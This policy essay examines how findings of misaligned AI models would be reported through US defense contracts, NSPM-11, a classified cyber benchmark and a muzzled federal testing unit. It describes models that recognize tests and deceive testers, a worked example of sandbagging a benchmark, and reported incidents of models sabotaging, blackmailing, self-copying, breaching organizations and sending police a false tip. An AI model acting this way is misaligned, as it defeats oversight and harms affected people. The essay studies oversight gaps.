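Writing in Semafor in August 2026, Reed Albergotti defended the government's secret framework for testing frontier models. He acknowledged the critics' main point, that nobody approves drugs or tests cars by secret methods. But he argued that the government was not hiding the ball, because "there isn't a ball to hide yet". Nobody knows exactly how large language models work, and no agency can certify one as safe. He thought the tests could give the government a head start on new capabilities, which may be valuable for cyber attack and defense and worth keeping private.

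This is a reasonable defense of keeping cyber results secret, but a weaker one for keeping misalignment warnings secret. Even if there was little to hide in August 2026, a tester could later find a deceptive model, and the same secrecy would then cover that finding. Albergotti also says that most knowledge of AI safety is in the private sector, which suggests that government testers would need outside help to judge what they found.

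Albergotti compares AI with early airplanes, which became safe over decades of regulation and scientific progress. This kind of learning works best when investigators publish the causes of accidents. He concedes that people who fear a permanent loss of control will reject the comparison, because they think humanity can't risk making that mistake in order to learn from it.

### Where the two views part

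Both sides think that commercial pressure leads labs to neglect safety, and neither trusts the labs to report everything. They disagree about four things.

Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner both expect the president to know that the project exists. Kokotajlo thinks the company's leaders would control what the president hears about its dangers, while Harris and Harris think officials could bypass those leaders. Executives would have strong reasons to resist this, so success would depend heavily on whether officials insist on direct access before they need it.

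Aschenbrenner does not want to repeat the Manhattan Project's secrecy toward Congress. He suggests Senate confirmation for the project's key officials and expects Congress to be involved anyway because the project would cost trillions. Congress's involvement is less certain under Harris and Harris's proposal, in which private investors fund most of the work on capabilities while the government funds security, control and oversight. A project funded this way could get quite far before it needed much from Congress.

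Harris and Harris would bring in universities and specialist auditors as outside checks, but they also want stricter vetting of everyone on the project. A senior researcher at one leading lab told them that well over half of frontier lab researchers were born abroad. Many of the people best able to check a warning might therefore struggle to get access, although Harris and Harris propose expanding a program that admits foreign experts to national laboratories. Kokotajlo's compromise would let outsiders examine the safety arguments without joining the project.

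The effect of classification on warnings depends on what labs would disclose without it. Kokotajlo compares a secret project with a more open one, while Aschenbrenner and the Harris brothers compare a government project with labs that keep warnings from officials but cannot keep their technology from spies. Each comparison favors the view of those who make it. If labs would publish their most serious findings on their own, classification would remove a check that already works. The public would lose little if labs would bury those findings anyway, and the engineer might then reach someone with the power to stop the project.

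## What defense contracts with AI labs say about safety findings

Frontier labs already run models on classified military networks, so both views can be compared with real agreements. The published terms cover at length what the military may do with a model, but contain almost nothing about what should happen when someone finds a fault in it.

### From the 2025 awards to classified networks

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Since March 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used Claude Gov, a group of models for national security customers. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI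 reportedly received awards with the same ceiling.

The classified work soon involved more companies. OpenAI reached an agreement for classified deployment on 27 February 2026. In May the department announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. The fact sheet does not list the companies or the terms. OpenAI has published a few clauses of its own contract. Anthropic's arrangement is better documented because the company described it in a lawsuit and the government did not dispute the description.

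### Who can watch the model at work

After Anthropic delivers Claude Gov to the department or to a defense contractor, it can see little of how the model is used. The company cannot read the department's prompts. A monitoring tool records a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot block anything. The company also cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model. Before the department approves a new model, its staff and outside cloud providers test it with prompts that imitate real work. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests and only responds to the department's feedback and requests.

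If the imagined engineer's lab had such an arrangement, she could still find the fault before delivery. After delivery she would have no logs to study, and the first person who could notice the fault would be a military user or a government tester. That person would have to work out that the model behaves differently under test without having seen how the lab trained it. The risk scores probably wouldn't help much, since they appear to measure what users ask for rather than whether the model answers honestly.

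The government can report a problem to the lab, and it did so at least once. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix this. But the CDC was using the commercial version, and users notice refusals immediately, while they can't report mistakes that a model conceals from them. Anthropic told the court that, apart from the negotiations over usage limits, it had "only ever received positive feedback" from government customers about Claude's performance. Perhaps nothing went wrong, or perhaps problems went unnoticed or unreported, but Anthropic had no way to check for itself.

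The blogger thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, says Anthropic was more closely involved, with engineers who could monitor queries and software that could refuse requests. The blogger adds that nobody outside knows whether the contract guaranteed this access. The court's account contradicts the claims about monitoring and refusals. It is more reliable, because the government was trying to show that Anthropic could interfere with deployed models and so had a strong reason to challenge that account. Individual engineers may have seen some queries at the department's invitation, but the company could not look at them on its own initiative.

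### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI describes an arrangement that leaves it with more control. According to *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), its models run only in the cloud, and the company operates the safety software around them and updates the classifiers that check how the department uses them. Cleared OpenAI engineers help the government, with cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". If this works as described, people with both the right expertise and clearance could see a model misbehave on a classified network. Harris and Harris want something similar for their proposed project.

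However, these promises appear in OpenAI's commentary, not in the contract clauses it quotes. Those clauses let the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", restrict its use in surveillance and autonomous weapons, and refer to a department directive that requires testing of autonomous systems. None of them requires anyone to report a model's misbehavior, whether to OpenAI, senior officials or Congress.

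OpenAI does not say whether its cleared researchers can read complete logs, or whether they may describe a fault to colleagues without clearances. It also does not say who makes the final decision if the researchers think a model is unsafe and the department disagrees. The unpublished parts of the contract may cover all of this. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms, but a misaligned model would not be a breach by the government. The company also mentions a planned working group of lab leaders, cloud providers and department officials, which would discuss emerging capabilities, among other things. Someone could raise a warning there, although OpenAI does not describe that as the group's purpose.

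### The two limits Anthropic kept

In the fall of 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses" of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It could not enforce either technically, so the limits depended on the department keeping its word. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services.

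Anthropic based its position partly on how the model behaves. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He wrote that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of its models' capabilities and failure modes. This was a safety judgment about the model's competence. The dispute was about permitted uses, and Anthropic did not claim that Claude had deceived its testers or escaped anyone's control.

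When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.

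Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department the same day.

The department used two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the first statute covers sabotage by an adversary, which did not describe Anthropic. The judge noted that Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memo justified the designation, had emailed Amodei about a possible contract the day after Hegseth formally made the designation.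 Michael wrote, "I think we are very close here". The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

In September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The majority did not think this statute required malicious intent, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). It thought the department could reasonably worry about a model refusing to cooperate during an operation, relying on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. The majority attributed the designation to the contract term Anthropic had refused and saw no connection with its safety advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C.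 Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

This second designation remains in force, while a permanent injunction blocks the first (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018.

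### What another lab might conclude

The dispute showed other labs that an objection can put a company's revenue at risk. Anthropic expected the full set of restrictions to cut its defense-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about being associated with it. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 38 employees of major AI companies told the California court that the government's actions could discourage professional debate about the risks of AI.

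A lab could draw the narrow lesson that it should not refuse a contract term the department insists on. The D.C. Circuit's explanation supports this reading. A commander has good reason to resent a usage limit, which takes a decision away from him, and still welcome a warning that a misaligned model may not follow his orders. The government also kept listening to Anthropic on other subjects. In April the company briefed senior officials at several agencies on its new model Mythos, and it later gave government partners access.

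More worryingly, the department may have used a concern about Claude's reliability as part of its case for excluding Anthropic. In his memo, Michael counted it against the company that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude in a military system. He later explained that an unnamed executive had made the remark to a software vendor. Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company had no objection to that use. The court could not tell from the record whether the executive had doubted the morality or legality of the operation or Claude's ability to do the job, which would be a reliability concern.

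According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government gave up its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, but the D.C. Circuit still found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. A lab that reports a deceptive model might therefore be giving the department evidence that its own product is a supply-chain risk. A cautious lawyer would notice this possible reading, although neither court considered such a report.

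Public warnings about AI in general may also hurt the labs that make them. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a think tank aligned with Trump cited Anthropic's statements about the threats from frontier models when it supported the Pentagon in court. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

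None of this gives a lab a good reason to hide a serious fault, because the department might discover it and would then have much better grounds to end the contract. The lab is more likely to delay reporting it. The imagined engineer's managers might want a remedy ready before they tell the contract officer, and they might describe the fault as a routine performance issue. They would be especially reluctant to recommend that the military stop using the model, since that would look most like what the department punished Anthropic for.

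### What NSPM-11 requires

President Trump extended the department's position to other national security agencies on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum replaced a Biden administration policy. It directs agencies to adopt AI faster and requires the systems they adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

Its best-known provision requires agencies to ensure that no vendor is able to prevent the use of a fielded system, to disable or degrade it, or to "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. The wording leaves it unclear whether approval would also permit a vendor to disable a system. The White House's fact sheet suggests that it would, describing a ban on disabling, degrading or modifying a system "without prior approval".

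On either reading, a lab that discovers a dangerous fault in a fielded model cannot withdraw the model on its own. It has to persuade officials to act, so its warning matters more than it would if the lab could switch the model off. Even officials who agree may need time to replace the model. According to Anthropic's undisputed evidence, developers can't patch a model like Claude the way they patch ordinary software. They have to train a replacement, which the department then tests before approving. Officials could stop using the faulty model in the meantime if they were willing to do without it.

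The provision may also conflict with OpenAI's arrangement, which OpenAI said in February gave it "full discretion" over its safety software. If the company updated a classifier to contain a newly discovered fault, and the update blocked some military requests, the department could argue that it had degraded the system. The statement came three months before the memorandum, so it does not settle which rule would prevail.

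Agencies must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The requirement also covers subcontractors, and agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Ward & Berry, in *Harden It or Ship It?*, calls the provision unusually consequential because it turns broad policy language into a serious contracting remedy.

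A single fault report would hardly amount to a repeated pattern, though a lab that kept asking officials to suspend its models might worry more about termination. But the same policies require controllable systems, so a company that repeatedly hid evidence that its model was deceptive would arguably violate them too. The termination rule could encourage honest reporting if officials made clear that they would use it against companies that hide such evidence.

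### How the memorandum treats misbehaving models

NSPM-11 defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's "operation and outcomes" and take corrective action. This is a sensible standard, but a government tester could wrongly believe that a system meets it. The engineer's model would appear controllable in the tests it recognized as tests, so the monitoring would have to include disguised tests or examine the model's ordinary work to find the problem.

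The definition of "AI incident response" is narrower, covering preparation for and recovery from "performance degradation or data loss or spillage", including technical malfunctions and adversarial attacks. A model that completes its assigned tasks while deceiving its testers might show none of these. The published memorandum never uses the term outside the list of definitions. It neither requires anyone to report an incident nor names an office to receive reports. The phrase may have survived from an earlier draft, or the classified annex may use it.

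That annex was due within 90 days, by 3 September, along with a governance policy that has to include reporting requirements and an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The defense secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the director of national intelligence had to submit standard methods for testing AI systems by 3 October. Two White House officials review the methods before any publication. The annex is secret and agencies will publish the testing methods only "where appropriate", so a lack of public information about either would not show that officials had missed a deadline. If the methods aren't published, the labs' uncleared researchers also couldn't say whether the tests could catch a model that recognizes when it is being tested. Executive Order 14409, a separate order of the same month, governs the testing of frontier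 models before release.

The published text of NSPM-11 requires no report to Congress, although other laws may require agencies to inform it. An agency head who exempts a company from the termination rule must tell the president's national security and science advisers in writing within 30 days. The statute behind the first Anthropic designation requires the defense secretary to notify congressional committees when he excludes a supplier, but NSPM-11 does not require anyone to tell Congress when the department has reason to distrust a model.

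### Assurance through the chain of command

On a favorable reading, the memorandum makes particular people responsible for AI systems and builds the means to check them. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* (Nguyen and Horowitz), Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the government is managing its dependence on technology it did not build. In his account, agencies will test systems before deployment, monitor them in use and be able to cut them off when they go wrong, while commanders and agency heads answer for the results. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also welcomed the memorandum. Its statement, *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* (Rocco), cites the updated policies and the plans to hire technical talent.

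A commander who will answer for a failure has a reason to ask about warnings early and the power to suspend a system without waiting for a company. But a warning could also embarrass the commander, so accountability within the chain of command works better if testers can report outside their own unit. The memorandum does not create a channel for this, and other rules would determine the engineer's rights under whistleblower law.

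Critics doubt that the safeguards will get much attention. The Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing speed of adoption. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC says the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with the Biden policy than the White House admits. He supports the emphasis on human accountability but questions whether anyone will trust this administration to carry it out. He wants Congress to keep paying attention, and Nguyen wants it to write the main assurance and accountability mechanisms into law.

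Legislation would help most if it included a reporting duty. The memorandum doesn't prevent an agency from creating one, and the unpublished policies may already include one. But a duty created in secret would give labs and outside experts little reason to expect their warnings to reach anyone.

### A misaligned model as an insider

Agencies already have programs to detect people who misuse authorized access. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, June 2026) proposes extending these programs to AI, arguing that a model with access to secret networks can leak information or commit sabotage much as an employee can. Mark Beall, one of the paper's co-authors, also co-wrote the Harris brothers' 2024 report.

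The argument for treating AI models as insider risks has two parts. First, agencies are giving models more access. The Defense Department has put AI models on networks at its highest security levels, and GenAI.mil has more than 1.3 million users. Second, researchers have seen models sabotage tasks, attempt blackmail, try to copy themselves out of a system and lie to the people overseeing them. The usual definitions of insider risk include harm that a person causes unwittingly, so agencies would not have to decide whether a model intends harm. But most existing policies refer to "a person" or "personnel", so the programs built on them may not cover models.

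Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that bad behavior in adversarial tests does not show that a model will behave the same way in use. They recommend testing models in the settings where agencies will deploy them, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls to limit the damage if testing and monitoring both fail. They also want agencies to decide in advance which behavior would lead to a model losing its access, and to set clear procedures for containment and formal review.

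Pistillo and colleagues go too far in claiming that the two kinds of insider are "functionally indistinguishable". An employee who leaks documents is one person, while a fault in a model may be present in every copy the military runs. The comparison is still useful for misalignment warnings, because it would make a model's strange behavior a security matter that someone has a duty to investigate, rather than a product complaint. Under the arrangement Anthropic described, the investigators could all be people who had never worked on the model. Their paper does not specify who should receive the reports, or whether an agency should tell the lab, which may be selling the same model to other customers.

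## Federal testing of frontier models in secret since June 2026

Government testers outside the military may also discover that a model is misaligned. Until June 2026, the main federal tester was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small civilian unit that published some of its results. President Trump then ordered agencies to build a classified benchmark and let the director of the NSA decide which models exceed it. Officials also told CAISI to stop publishing.

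### How CAISI worked before the order

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. It announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

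By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models the public had never seen, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Labs frequently gave it versions with reduced or no safeguards, so its testers could observe behavior that ordinary users would not. Specialists from other agencies could join the tests and regularly gave feedback through an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also supported testing in classified environments, so some of the secrecy predates the June order.

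If a CAISI tester had found the imagined engineer's fault, the lab and several agencies could have heard about it quickly, but the public had no assurance that it would. In its announcement, NIST described benefits for companies' products and for the government's understanding of AI but did not promise to publish what testers found.

CAISI nevertheless published assessments of what models could do and how they compared. It also worked with outsiders on its methods. According to NIST, for example, it helped analyze a competition run with Gray Swan, an AI security company, and expected to receive data on the attack strategies participants submitted. Such work lets people outside the government notice weaknesses in the government's tests.

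### A report withheld without classification

Even unclassified findings were not always released. In the fall of 2024, outside participants in a red-teaming exercise for NIST deliberately attacked AI systems to find their weaknesses, then documented the vulnerabilities and their methods in a report. One participant noted in *unofficial publication* (2025) that the report was never released, and invited readers to draw their own conclusions from the date, January 2025.

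Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials had withheld the report to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder. A former NIST employee said it was already "very difficult" to release similar studies under President Biden. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so the political explanation depends on these insiders' accounts.

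Officials may have suppressed the report because they feared the new administration's reaction, but the administration might not have objected. As The Decoder pointed out, its AI action plan of July 2025 called for exactly this kind of red-teaming.

Because the participants were free to talk, WIRED could publish a story about their work in August 2025. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), a paper by some of the organizers, then reviewed the exercise. The public learned about the work most of a year late and without the official report. If the exercise had been classified, the participants would have risked prosecution by describing it. The report was about weaknesses that attackers could exploit, not misalignment, but a politically awkward misalignment warning could meet the same resistance.

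### What the June order covers

The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), took effect on 2 June. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for labs.

The benchmark assesses a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". Tech Policy Press gives the example of finding or exploiting software vulnerabilities at scale. The agencies set a threshold, and a model above it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science and technology adviser, the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and, as appropriate, other defense officials. The commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, has a consulting role in designing the benchmark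 and framework. The order does not list him among the officials to consult about individual models, and it does not mention CAISI.

Agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a lab may not learn how its own model performed. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, complained that labs cannot see or contest the benchmark (Breaking Defense, 2026). The order provides no appeal and creates no right that a lab could enforce in court. Koopman also said that the designation "isn't voluntary at all". This is true of released models, which the NSA can presumably test without a lab's consent, but the agency would normally need the lab to provide access to an unreleased model.

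Under the voluntary framework, a lab can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners, though it could offer less time, such as a week. The lab can also help choose those partners. Confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements protect the lab during this access, but they might also restrict what government testers can tell outsiders about a fault.

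Section 3 does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval before release. If a test goes very badly, officials have to persuade the lab to wait or find another legal power to delay the release. A misalignment warning could therefore reach the director of the NSA intact and still not delay the model's release.

### Where a misalignment finding would go

A model's hacking ability does not show whether it is misaligned, for example whether it would break into computers without authorization or lie to its testers. Section 3 of the order requires a benchmark for hacking ability but does not mention deception or loss of control. The order also does not assign anyone to receive a tester's finding that a model is misaligned.

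This is an omission rather than suppression, since there is no public evidence that any official acting under the order has learned of a misaligned model and stopped the report. Testers remain free to tell their superiors about such a model, and the NSA could add tests for deception on its own initiative. The unpublished framework may already include them. If it doesn't, a warning depends on a tester deciding that strange behavior matters even though her job is to measure something else.

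The rest of the order mostly treats AI as a tool that people use well or badly. Section 4 tells the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Section 2 sets up a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies find software vulnerabilities, confirm them and distribute patches. The clearinghouse was due by 2 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It will give people an obvious place to report software flaws, but the order creates no equivalent for reporting that a model has the wrong aims.

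The omission could also spoil the cyber results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the benchmark has 100 hacking tasks and a model is covered if it completes at least 60. A model that can complete 80 recognizes the test, deliberately fails 30 of them and scores 50. The director of the NSA does not designate it, and the lab releases it without giving the government the early access meant for dangerous models.

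A score can hide other problems too. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Older tests checked only whether the booking was correct, so they could miss a serious mistake made along the way. Similarly, a hacking test that records only whether a model reached its target could miss that the model also broke into a computer outside the test.

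The order may give covered models to organizations poorly equipped to notice such faults. Section 2 directs CISA to issue guidance that helps agencies, local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure obtain AI security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The examples include rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. These organizations would badly need to be warned of misalignment, but the order does not require anyone to send them the government's assessments.

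### The halt to CAISI's reports

In the week after the order, news came out that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented the order. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, the White House had also made CAISI remove its announcement of the May agreements. CAISI kept evaluating models and sharing information with other agencies, so the halt cut off only the public and outside researchers.

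The reported disagreements were mostly about who should control testing. Some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more influence, and objected that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI argued for preserving CAISI's power. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow innovation. A White House spokeswoman said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. None of these accounts suggests that officials imposed the halt to hide a particular finding, though the halt would hide such a finding if CAISI made one later.

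CAISI was also in a weak position to resist. In April the White House had forced out CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days of his appointment. His replacement resigned after a few months. The unit's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. By 8 November CAISI still had no permanent director and was not publishing, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). By then it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Officials had originally linked the halt to implementing the June order. The order's main deadline passed on 1 August, so the halt has lasted at least three months longer than that explanation suggests, unless officials count later work as implementation.

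Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Supporters think this could give the unit more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the AI industry.

If a CAISI tester found a deceptive model, she might now reach the president's staff without going through several layers of the Commerce Department. But the same staff could ask her to soften the finding before anyone else saw it, and an informal arrangement may leave little record of what she originally wrote. The Associated Press reported no case of this. The risk would be smaller if CAISI still published its own version of the finding.

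### The framework that nobody outside may read

The White House said it had completed the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. More than a month later, the text was still not public, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

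The June order requires a classified benchmark, but it does not require agencies to classify the framework, which describes how labs and the government deal with each other. Officials may have good reasons to withhold parts of the framework, but they cannot cite section 3 as requiring them to keep all of it secret.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested records about the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. By mid-September the government had produced 132 pages, which the group shared with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, qualified the headline with "Very partly" and described the framework as a way of evaluating which models companies can release. The order's text does not support that description because it rules out mandatory approval, though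 officials could still pressure a lab privately.

Protect Democracy and the government also reached an agreement about the records in September. But the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined in a letter to provide key documents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* made the letter public on 2 November. Cairncross, who had told CAISI to stop publishing, heads that office.

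Even if Protect Democracy won in court on every point, the case might not reveal a misalignment warning. The group asked about the framework, so it might learn whether testers have to look for deception and whom they must tell. But the agencies would probably classify individual test results, and the labs would object to releasing their commercial secrets. Knowing the procedure would still help outsiders judge whether a warning had any chance of getting through.

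### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump met the leaders of the largest AI companies in late September and announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI in general. The group is another possible route for warnings. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its members include Vice President Vance and Defense Secretary Hegseth.

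The White House has released few details, so most of what the public knows comes from press accounts of the group's charter. According to the summary of these accounts in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the group has 120 days to report to the president and his chief of staff on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the effects of excessive regulation. If the period began in mid-October, when the group started work, the report is due around mid-February 2027.

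The charter proposes examining whether the law should require labs to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. The group has already told labs to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate a failure to take responsibility, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

A reporting duty would address the biggest gap in the June order, but its value for misalignment warnings depends on how "incident" is defined. The engineer's model ignores access limits, which might count as an attempt to bypass safeguards. But if it has only concealed mistakes in a test, a company lawyer could reasonably conclude that this is neither a breach nor a hack and advise against reporting it.

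Labs may also worry about who will read the reports. One of the group's three vice chairs is Emil Michael, whose memo justified the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. Another is Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which can take legal action against companies that deceive consumers. These officials have the power to respond to a warning, but a lab may want to know how they will use that power before it reports a problem.

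The group's latest known output is more specific. On 3 December its members met the six companies that signed the administration's voluntary AI accord in September: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates they agreed on. By 31 December each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and the companies will announce a process for controls that "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas", so that models do not access computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards should be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review their compliance.

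These commitments mention alignment explicitly, unlike section 3 of the June order. An external auditor could also provide a second expert opinion on the engineer's finding. But the companies will choose and pay the auditors, and none of the published milestones requires an auditor to tell the government about a misaligned model. The Associated Press noted in November that the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance with the accord. The December dates partly address this, since the public can check whether companies have announced their controls on time.

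### Good and bad reasons for secrecy

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the June order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep the United States ahead in AI. The order also aims to protect American intellectual property from theft. It does not explain why the benchmark has to be classified, but there are sensible reasons.

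A public list of models and their hacking abilities could help criminals choose which one to misuse. Published test questions would let labs train their models to pass, a problem the Harris brothers described in 2024. Labs might also stop giving the government unreleased models that lack safeguards if they expected the details to leak. These are good reasons to keep the test questions, exact results and access arrangements secret.

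The procedure for handling a warning is less sensitive. A hacker gains little from learning that testers look for deception, or that they must report a warning to a particular office within a week. Tech Policy Press counts the classified benchmark among the order's gaps in transparency and accountability. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that decisions with such consequences for the public "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye". His main concerns were consumer protection, privacy and civil rights, but his argument applies at least as well to misaligned models, which could harm people who never chose to use them.

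### What is known to reach each audience

Labs have the best access to evidence about their own models, but they can't count on learning what the government found. CAISI's agreements were meant to let labs use its results to improve their products. Under section 3, a lab sees an assessment only to the extent officials consider appropriate. If an NSA tester caught a model deceiving her, the engineers who could trace the fault to its training might never learn of it.

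Senior decision-makers are better placed to learn of a misalignment finding. Under the June order, the NSA director receives the cyber results and must consult senior officials before designating a model. The president's staff may also hear from CAISI, and the Super Intelligence Force reports to the president himself. No public evidence shows whether a misalignment finding has reached them through any of these channels. The formal channel was designed for hacking scores, and the others are informal or only a few months old.

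Section 3 does not require anyone to inform Congress. Members' questions in August suggest that at least some did not know why CAISI's reports had stopped. Committees may have received unannounced classified briefings, and the agencies' duties under other laws remain in force.

Outside researchers have lost the most since June. They used to read CAISI's assessments and could criticize its methods in public. The order allows agencies to share assessments with researchers, but officials choose the recipients and may not include the people most likely to challenge a test.

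The public knows that the benchmark and the framework exist, and it has 132 pages of records that don't include the key documents. It has not been told officially which labs have taken part or whether the NSA has designated any model, and it cannot tell whether testers have found a misaligned one. For now, most of what people outside the government learn about misbehaving models depends on what the labs decide to disclose.

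## How AI labs disclosed misbehaving models in 2026 without classification

Between July and October 2026, the public learned of several incidents in which AI models had acted against their developers' intentions. There is no public sign that any of the work was classified, so the main obstacle to disclosure was commercial secrecy. Disclosure under commercial secrecy is the baseline for judging a classified project.

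| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the affected party or government learned | When the public learned | What brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breach three organizations | From April | 24 July | 27 July, for the two that Anthropic could reach | 30 July | Anthropic's own review, prompted by OpenAI's admission |
| Google's incident | May | — | — | September | Press reports, which Google then confirmed |
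| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | — | 10 September | — | — |
| OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Warning signs from late May; link to the attack found on 20 July | Hugging Face detected it by 16 July; OpenAI came forward on 20 July | 16 July (attack); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face's announcement |
| Anthropic's model sends police a false tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | By 10 October | Anthropic's own review |
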